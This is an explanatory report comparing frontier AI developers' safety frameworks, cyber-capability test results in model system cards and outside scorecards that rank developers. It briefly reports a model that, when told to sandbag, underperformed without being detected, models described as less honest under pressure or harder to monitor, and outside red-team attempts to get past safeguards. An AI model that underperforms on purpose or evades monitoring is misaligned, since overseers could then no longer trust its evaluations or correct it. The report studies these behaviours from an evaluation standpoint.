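These rules would lead to different results if, for example, a developer's filters stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model whose filters stopped 80 percent. Under OpenAI's clause, the developer could let its own rate fall to 85 percent if it met the other conditions and announced the change. Under Google DeepMind's, it could count the rival's weak filters as one reason to accept the remaining risk of its own release. Under Anthropic's, it would still have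 to meet its existing minimum.

Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" may work as an unstated clause of the same kind. If the comparison includes rival models, each competitor's release makes Meta's next model less likely to reach the critical level.

The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. An attacker whom one developer turns away can go to another. Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

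Critics can answer that the clauses may produce the result Anthropic fears. If several companies each adjust to the least careful one, safeguards weaken across the industry. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival limits this decline but doesn't prevent it, because "more protective" could mean only slightly more. The argument about attackers is also incomplete, because a second poorly guarded model adds some risk even when a similar one is already public. It gives an attacker another chance if the first model refuses, fails or becomes unavailable.

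The clauses are also difficult to apply honestly, because a company needs to know how good its rivals' safeguards are. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its competitor commitments apply. OpenAI sets a higher standard, rigorous confirmation, but would have to rely largely on what the rival has published. A company that wants to relax its own safeguards has an incentive to read a rival's vague report as evidence of weak safeguards.

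## Safety test results in the reports on three leading models

A developer promises in its framework to test its models, then publishes the results in model reports. Hacking ability is a good area for comparison because Anthropic and OpenAI both ran the same two public tests of it, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. However, they scored ExploitBench differently, so the model with the higher score isn't necessarily more capable.

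### The reports and their ratings

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer versions, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The scores below are for the September models.

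Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organizations it has vetted.

Google's report has separate sections on cybersecurity, elicitation and external testing. Google assesses the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks against the critical and tracked levels in its own framework. OpenAI and Anthropic also rate their models on their own scales.

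OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the upper level in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers but acknowledged that the model was getting closer to the upper one. To reach the upper tier, a model must carry out cyber operations entirely by itself and develop novel offensive capabilities, which Anthropic had not yet seen. A model could plausibly meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" without meeting Anthropic's definition of its upper tier.

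The wording of the definitions matters even when an outsider does the testing. The security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition refers to "well-protected" systems. A system could be well protected without being fully hardened, so the two conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

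Test scores don't automatically determine the ratings either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision to rate the newer model below its threshold for novel biological weapons, but still wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

### The cyber tests

All the tests in the table measure how well a model can find or exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's scores come from three accounts of its results: Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A dash means that the other company developed the test for its own use.

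| Test | What the model has to do | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, scored in 16 steps | Average of 11.80 steps; 12.61 with reminders to keep trying; 222 complete attacks in 410 runs | 100 percent, pooled over five attempts at each flaw |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws in a wider range of software into working attacks | More tasks solved than Mythos 5 | 42.4 percent |
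| OSS-Fuzz | Find flaws in fully patched open-source software and begin to exploit them | Top grade on 17 targets; some progress in 78.7 percent of trials | – |
| Firefox 147 | Build working attacks from known crashes in an old version of the browser | 245 successes in 250 trials (98.0 percent) | – |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit flaws from the previous three months | – | 39.0 percent |

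Anthropic ran its four tests itself with the safeguards off. OpenAI also ran the public versions of ExploitBench and ExploitGym without its released product's safeguards.

The scores also depend on the companies' limits on attempts, turns and time. On ExploitBench, Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 41 flaws in each of two modes, with up to 300 turns per attempt. On ExploitGym, it gave the model either two or six hours per task. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defenses, so a score of 98 percent there doesn't mean the model could break into a fully protected browser 98 percent of the time.

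Anthropic compares these scores with those of earlier Claude models and gives no human baseline. Readers can see that Mythos 5.1 produced more working attacks than Mythos 5, but not how a professional security researcher would have done in the same time.

### How repeated attempts change a score

If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. A developer could truthfully report either figure.

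Pooling doesn't always raise a score this much. Another model might solve one fifth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. Its average would also be 20 percent, but pooling more attempts wouldn't raise its score.

| Attempts at each task | 20 percent chance on every task | Always solves one fifth of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 3 | 49 percent | 20 percent |
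| 5 | 67 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 | 89 percent | 20 percent |

A reader who knows only the average therefore can't work out the pooled score. That takes the results for each task.

The same problem affects the two companies' ExploitBench results. Socket explains that OpenAI's 100 percent combines the abilities the model showed across five attempts at each flaw. Anthropic's most prominent figures are averages over individual attempts. Its model completed the attack in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts at each flaw would produce at least one complete attack about 98 percent of the time. If the model always succeeded with some flaws and never with others, the figure would stay at 54 percent.

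Anthropic's results could therefore fit a large gap between the two models or almost none. Anthropic also reports the share of steps its model completed across three randomly chosen attempts at each flaw, which is closer to OpenAI's measure but still uses fewer attempts. The company warns that its results may not be directly comparable with public leaderboard entries that vendors produced under their deployed conditions.

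The more useful number depends on the reader's purpose. The pooled score is a better guide to the danger from an attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed, because that attacker needs only one success. A bank that wants to check its software with a model cares more about how often a single attempt works, because its staff would have to sort the successes from the failures.

### Other reasons similar tests give different numbers

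Each ExploitGym task ends in success or failure, which seems to make results easier to compare. But *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the test, describes 898 tasks, while Anthropic used 869. This difference alone could change a score only slightly. A model that solved 381 of the 898 tasks would score 42.4 percent. Without the 29 missing tasks, it would score between 40.5 percent, if it had solved all 29, and 43.8 percent, if it had solved none.

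Other settings probably matter more. Testers can run each task with the software's standard defenses on or off, and they choose how long the model may work. They also choose how to judge whether a successful attack used the intended flaw or a different one. Anthropic had the model it was testing make this judgment. This may work well, but companies that each use their own model as judge could apply different standards.

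A model may also remember flaws from its training. OpenAI warns that earlier exposure to old flaws may have inflated its result on the public ExploitBench. The company therefore built a version with flaws from the previous three months, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5 percent, according to noze. Memory may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100 percent on the public test, since the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Anthropic's model could have the same advantage on the public test, because the test uses flaws from after 2023 and the model's training data runs to June 2026.

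Since both of OpenAI's tests are called ExploitBench, a customer who searches for the model's score could find either figure.

Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model could avoid detection. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, and Google's report has a section on deliberate underperformance in its biological tests. The possibility of sandbagging is a reason to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one, although none of these findings shows that a model underperformed on purpose in a cyber test.

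Tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic dropped one cyber test, CyberGym, from its system card because scores were too close to the maximum. The same may soon happen to the Firefox test, on which Mythos 5.1 failed only five times. A rival model that scored 99 percent on it would look almost identical, even if it were much better at harder tasks.

The internal tests do show progress within a company. When Anthropic changed the tasks in its test of how well safeguards resist an automated attacker, it retested three earlier models alongside Fable 5.1. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card and added the new results in an appendix, according to the card's online change log (OpenAI, 2026). Because the card can change, a score cited from it is easier to trace if the citation includes the date the card was read.

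### The tested model and the product

Developers switch safeguards off during these tests to find out what the underlying model can do, so the strong results in the table describe a version that most customers can't buy. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, for example, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and it reported no separate cyber scores for Fable.

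The filters can also affect ordinary work. The software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because of cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. A company that chose Fable based on Mythos's score on that test would get slightly worse performance than it expected.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on one biological test depended on the version tested and the safeguards in place. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused the test's requests when its separate filters were off. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Accurate reports on the same model could therefore have reached opposite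 conclusions.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The model broke into the network in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If other attempts cost about as much, ten would cost an attacker about $500.

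But the network had no security team watching it, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the cyber safeguards were off. The result is strong evidence about the underlying model but weak evidence about what a criminal could do with the public version.

The results of safeguard tests depend on what counts as a failure. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no method that worked across all tasks and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone, but it reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one involved permitted work and the other ten consisted of individual requests its policy allows. A developer with a stricter policy might have reported all 11 as failures.

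### How a bank could use the reports

A bank choosing between these models would probably use them to write software, answer staff questions and search documents. It would care more about whether a model leaks customer data or writes unsafe code than about whether it can attack a browser. The reports cover some of the bank's concerns well.

| The bank's question | What it can learn from the reports | What else it needs |
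|---|---|---|
| What may we use the model for? | General uses and restrictions; Anthropic also links to a policy on high-risk uses | A contract that covers the bank's own uses |
| Will the filters block our work? | Fable 5.1 should block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5 | A trial with its own programmers and security staff |
| Which model will answer us? | Flagged requests usually go from Fable to Opus 4.8 | A check of its own interface, and a contract term on substitutions |
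| What are the known failures? | Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models; GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor | Tests on banking tasks |
| Who else has tested the model? | Some names, methods and findings | The testers' full reports, which may be private |
| Will the developer monitor our work? | OpenAI monitors all tasks in which the model uses tools; Anthropic has sampled user traffic to test its filters | Contract terms on access to data and how long the developer keeps it |
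| Who pays if the model causes a loss? | Little, because these are technical documents | A contract and insurance |

The bank may also want stronger cyber abilities for its own defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI run programs that give vetted users wider access, and Google's report has a section on trusted access. A bank that joined such a program would use a configuration with different safeguards, so it should ask which results in the report apply to that configuration.

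Many of the companies' claims are about improvement over their own earlier models. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection. A bank whose model reads customers' emails is clearly exposed to such attacks, but it can't tell from these claims which model is safer. It could find out by running the same attacks on both products, each set up as its staff would use it.

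The bank may also learn little about a model's defensive ability from a good result on an offensive test. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 on 200 real tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities. The model produced working code in 59.8 percent of them but secure code in only 19.0 percent, and its overall performance was average on the company's leaderboard. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic's main cyber tests mostly measure attacking ability. Compagna's test is more relevant to a bank that wants safer software, though Endor Labs sells security products and has an interest in finding that AI-written code needs checking.

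#### Who is already using test results

Specialists are reading these documents closely and explaining them to others. Socket warned against treating OpenAI's test scores as interchangeable measures of hacking ability, and paddo used Anthropic's own table to calculate the downside of Fable's safeguards. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiled the public evidence on the cyber abilities of one earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Few customers would have time to do that for every supplier.

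Public bodies use outside results too. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the British test of the model, the country's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience. The advice was about defending against AI in general and did not help anyone choose a supplier. These examples also provide little evidence about banks, insurers and government buyers, which may use model reports in private negotiations.

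### Why developers withhold detail, and what a common format could include

Developers cite trade secrets and public safety as reasons to withhold details. In cybersecurity, the safety argument is strongest when a flaw is new. During a test involving recent software flaws, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers. Publishing them before they were fixed would have helped attackers.

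Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. This is a good reason to keep some questions secret, although secrecy makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

These arguments apply much less to test conditions. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a developer made five attempts, pooled the results and allowed six hours per task, but those facts can matter more than the score to a reader comparing two models.

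The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) has a table that records, in a common form, which dangers each developer tested for and what it disclosed about its methods. One entry lists eight challenges covering four skills, along with the test environment and the baselines. A table like this makes omissions easy to see, but it can include only what developers have chosen to publish.

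Developers could fill in a similar table themselves. For cyber tests, a useful entry would give:

- the exact model version, the test date and the active safeguards
- the number of tasks, with any that the developer left out
- the number of attempts at each task, with both the average and the pooled score
- the tools and the limits on time, turns or money
- who ran the test and who graded it
- any human baseline, and whether the model could have seen the tasks in training

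Anthropic's account of ExploitBench already includes most of this information. If OpenAI published its average score per attempt, or Anthropic published its pooled score over five attempts, readers could resolve much of the uncertainty about the two results without either company running another test.

Developers could keep this format even as they replace their tests. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a cyber ability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

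Standardizing the test conditions is harder. On ExploitBench, Anthropic used the basic software setup that the test's creators provide to everyone, which makes its score easier to compare. But requiring every developer to use the common setup might produce scores that are too low, because a company's own setup might draw more out of its model and give a better estimate of the danger. If each developer used its own setup, a high score could reflect either a more capable model or more skillful testers. Developers could report both scores, but they would have to run expensive tests twice.

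New York's new office or the developers' planned standards body could perhaps introduce such a format, and a large customer could ask for it before signing a contract.

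## Scorecards that rank developers' published practices

Comparing all twelve published safety frameworks requires reading more than 100 pages, not counting model reports. Several groups have done this reading and published scores. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the four best-known scorecards all rank Anthropic above OpenAI and place xAI last. Their rankings of the companies in between differ, largely because they measure different things.

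### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, produced the most detailed of these studies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve frameworks that METR had catalogued. It also graded how firm and detailed each commitment was, which METR had not done.

The team took its standard from industries with long experience of serious hazards, such as aviation and nuclear power, and turned it into 65 criteria in four dimensions:

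- risk identification: how the developer finds risks, including unfamiliar ones, and works out how they could cause harm
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the developer will accept, and which measurable thresholds trigger which safeguards
- risk treatment: the safeguards themselves, the evidence that they work and the monitoring after release
- risk governance: who decides, who can object, who audits and what outsiders learn

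Each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score. Within a dimension, the team gives more weight to the criteria it judges more important.

A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. Zero means the framework never mentions the subject, 50 percent means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent means it meets the highest possible standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

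One criterion is whether the developer states the most risk it will accept in each area, at least in words. Meta got 75 percent for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI got 50 percent because it gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

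Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria required 780 judgments. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more researchers then checked every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies. For each judgment, the team published a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement, more than 100,000 words in all, so readers can see the basis for any score they dispute.

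#### Which versions the team scored

The latest version of the paper dates from after February 2026, but most of the frameworks it covers are older. For Anthropic, the team scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The team chose this policy over Anthropic's separate legal framework because the policy was more comprehensive, so Anthropic's score is based on promises that California may not be able to enforce. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the team rescored them using Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and xAI's August 2025 version. The paper's quotations from OpenAI match version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

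Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions the team scored. SaferAI also updated its own ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The scores below are from the paper.

### What the scores show

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
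| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
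| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had complete entries in METR's catalogue, but their SaferAI scores range from 34 to 20 percent.

All twelve companies scored low on some of the same criteria. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. No company scored above 10 percent on stating in numbers how well its safeguards must work, for instance that attackers must get past them less than 1 percent of the time. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. But ten scored at least 50 percent on explaining how they decide whether to release a model.

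The scores are better suited to comparing frameworks with each other than to deciding whether any of them is good enough. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and point out that risk management in AI is very young compared with aviation or nuclear power, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't mean that it does a third of what is needed.

#### Limits that the team acknowledges

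The team graded only the commitments written in the frameworks. A company with strong internal practices and a short framework may score too low, and a company that breaks its commitments may score too high. The team replies that it chose practices developers ought to document publicly, so a low score still shows a gap in the framework.

SaferAI's method can also give a weak promise a good score because it can't detect some flaws. A developer could set clear thresholds that are far too high, or commit to an outside audit and then hire an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. Reasonable people may also disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent.

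SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which the paper discloses, because it helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The scorers may have favored work they had contributed to, but it is at least as likely that G42 scored well because its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for in a framework. Readers can check each of G42's scores against the published reasoning, but they can't tell from it how the other eleven companies would have scored with the same help.

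### The peer ceiling

None of the twelve companies comes close to what Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment that any of them has made on each criterion. They calculate it by multiplying the highest score on each criterion by the criterion's weight and adding up the results.

The invented example below has two developers and three criteria.

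| Criterion | Weight | Developer A | Developer B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Outside audits | 30% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 20% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 46% | 49.5% | 70% |

Developer A's total is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 90, or 46 percent. The ceiling uses A's thresholds, B's audits and A's whistleblower protection, which gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 90, or 70 percent. Each developer could gain more than 20 points by adopting practices the other already has.

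The ceiling for the twelve real frameworks is 54 percent, three times the median. It is the average of the ceilings for the four dimensions: 47 percent for identification, 39 for analysis and evaluation, 54 for treatment and 75 for governance. The paper's summary gives 51 percent overall because it uses 28 percent for analysis and evaluation instead of the 39 percent in the detailed results.

The best commitments come from many companies. Amazon described its protection against theft in the most detail, Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, NVIDIA committed to regular safety drills, and G42 promised a yearly outside audit. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria.

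The ceiling helps answer the argument that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one company has already made each of them. It also helps show why companies fall short. In governance, the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent, so good models exist but most companies haven't adopted them. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. In analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this part well.

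A written commitment isn't proof that the practice is feasible. Stelling and colleagues note that companies with less capable models face less pressure to carry out what they promise, so they risk less by making ambitious promises. The calculation also tends to push the ceiling up, because it counts only the highest score on each criterion. Adding a thirteenth company could raise the ceiling but never lower it, and a single overgenerous score can raise it too.

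### Three other scorecards

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index* about twice a year to make companies' practices "visible and comparable" and so create reputational pressure, according to the Index's two-page summary (2026). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators extend beyond documents to include the models' results on outside safety benchmarks, the companies' military work, and their response to incidents in which their products allegedly harmed people.

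The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public sources and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded all six. They had descriptions of each grade but no fixed weights for the indicators, so one expert could give the most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

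Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest domain was existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities; no developer scored above a D+ in it.

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences in score. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to C in July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+. The Institute also added two indicators and one expert between the two editions, and either addition could account for a change that small.

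The Institute assumes that companies' official statements are true, because it can't check them. It also scores companies on some things that aren't practices in the usual sense. One indicator under information sharing is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can lose credit on the second indicator for disagreeing with the proposed ban, even if it has disclosed everything about its own conduct.

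#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose. For example, a company earns credit for disclosing its energy use whether the figure is high or low. The index's 100 indicators cover the whole life of a model, and 34 of them concern what goes into building it, such as training data, computing power and energy. Catastrophic risk is a small part of the total.

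The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to submit their own transparency reports. For six that did not submit one, including Anthropic and xAI, they gathered public information with help from AI agents and checked the agents' findings by hand.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were in the middle group, which averaged 36. These five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

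IBM doesn't appear in any of the other three scorecards. Its score measures how much the company discloses about its models, which doesn't establish that they are safer than Anthropic's.

#### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch (2025) on his own. He scored seven companies in seven categories, each with a fixed weight. The largest weights were for risk assessment (27 percent), preventing models from scheming against their developers (21 percent), and helping other people's safety research (14 percent). He used whatever public information he could find about the companies' practices, and he called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

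In July 2025, Anthropic scored highest with 27 percent, followed by Google DeepMind with 21, OpenAI with 17, Meta with 5, xAI and Microsoft with 3 each, and DeepSeek with 1. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so it now describes an earlier period than the Institute's Index.

### Why the rankings disagree

The table shows the results for the five developers that appear in all four scorecards.

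| Developer | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | 27% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | 17% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | 21% | Middle group |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | 5% | Middle group |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | 3% | 14 out of 100 |

Meta and Google DeepMind are the puzzling pair. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. (The SaferAI paper quotes AI Lab Watch's figure for Google DeepMind as 20 percent, one point below the July table.)

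Investors have the same trouble with sustainability ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They traced the disagreement to three sources:

- scope: the agencies cover different subjects
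- measurement: they judge the same subject in different ways, as when one assesses a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits
- weights: they give the same subjects different importance

To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weights, Berg and his colleagues sorted all the agencies' indicators into one list of 64 categories and treated each rating as a weighted sum of category scores. They attributed differences to scope when they came from categories that only one agency covered. For categories that two agencies shared, they applied the same weights to both sets of scores and attributed any remaining difference to measurement. The rest came from weights. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, scope for 38 percent and weights for 6 percent.

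The full calculation isn't possible for the four AI scorecards because their scales differ too much, but answering the same three questions explains most of what happened to Meta and Google DeepMind.

#### Weights

Meta and Google DeepMind are so close in SaferAI's ranking that changing the weights of the four dimensions can change which company ranks higher. Averaging the four dimension scores gives Meta 21.25 percent and Google DeepMind 20.5 percent. If risk treatment counted for 40 percent and the other dimensions for 20 percent each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8 percent to 21.0 percent.

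Weights can't explain AI Lab Watch's result. The last column below shows how many points each category adds to Google DeepMind's lead.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
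| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |

Google DeepMind is ahead in every category, so no choice of weights could put Meta first.

#### Scope

Unlike SaferAI, Stein-Perlman gave developers credit for publishing safety research and helping outside researchers. This credit added 3.9 points to Google DeepMind's lead, which would still be more than 12 points without it.

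SaferAI bases a quarter of its score on governance, for which AI Lab Watch has no category. Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind comes entirely from governance; without it, both companies would average 23.3 percent. Google DeepMind scored badly there partly because its framework mentioned "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Version 3.1 of the framework has a new governance section, so Meta may no longer be ahead.

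#### Measurement

The scorecards differ most on testing for danger. Stein-Perlman scored what companies had done to find out whether their models were dangerous, giving Google DeepMind 29 percent and Meta 1 percent. SaferAI scored what companies promise in their frameworks, giving Meta 27 percent and Google DeepMind 21 percent on risk analysis and evaluation. Meta explains more concretely how a model might lead to a disaster, while Google DeepMind keeps more discretion with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

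Both rankings can be right, since Meta can have the more specific framework and Google DeepMind the better record of testing. The rankings differ in measurement if promises about testing and actual testing are two ways of judging the same subject, and in scope if they are separate subjects.

SaferAI chose to assess only companies' promises. Its first ratings, in 2024, also used model reports and research papers. It dropped those sources because large companies publish more, model reports vary in depth even within one company, and a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned.

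Scorecards can disagree even when they use the same indicators. In its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but its own experts assign the grades. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while SaferAI ranked Meta higher. The experts saw newer evidence and chose their own weights, so judgment may explain only part of the difference in ranking.

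Berg and his colleagues also found a "rater effect," in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to give it higher marks in individual categories. The Institute's experts could show the same bias, since an expert who grades several domains sees a company's whole record. Outsiders can't test for it because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The Institute's scorecard uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research and SaferAI's indicators, so the three scorecards' agreement in ranking Anthropic first is weaker evidence than three independent rankings would be.

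A deployer can avoid much of this confusion by first deciding what it wants to know. SaferAI's criteria suit a deployer that wants to know what a developer has committed to, and its 780 explanations are more useful for that than its ranking. The Institute's risk assessment domain is more relevant to a deployer that cares about outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in that domain, while Meta got a D+.

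### Whether scores change what developers do

Stelling and colleagues say scoring might improve safety because a company can see exactly which of its rivals' commitments it hasn't made, and investors and customers can ask about a low score. Earlier research also suggests that developers respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

The clearest evidence that scorecards can increase disclosure comes from the Transparency Index. In its first edition, in 2023, ten companies averaged 37 out of 100. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. The reports included new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, a direct effect of the Index, since companies wrote the reports for it. Some companies set up internal processes to produce this information.

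The average fell back to about 41 in 2025, erasing much of the gain. Meta's score dropped by 29 points, about half, and Mistral's by 37. The average fell partly because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and because newcomers such as xAI scored low. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, whose score was among the highest, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

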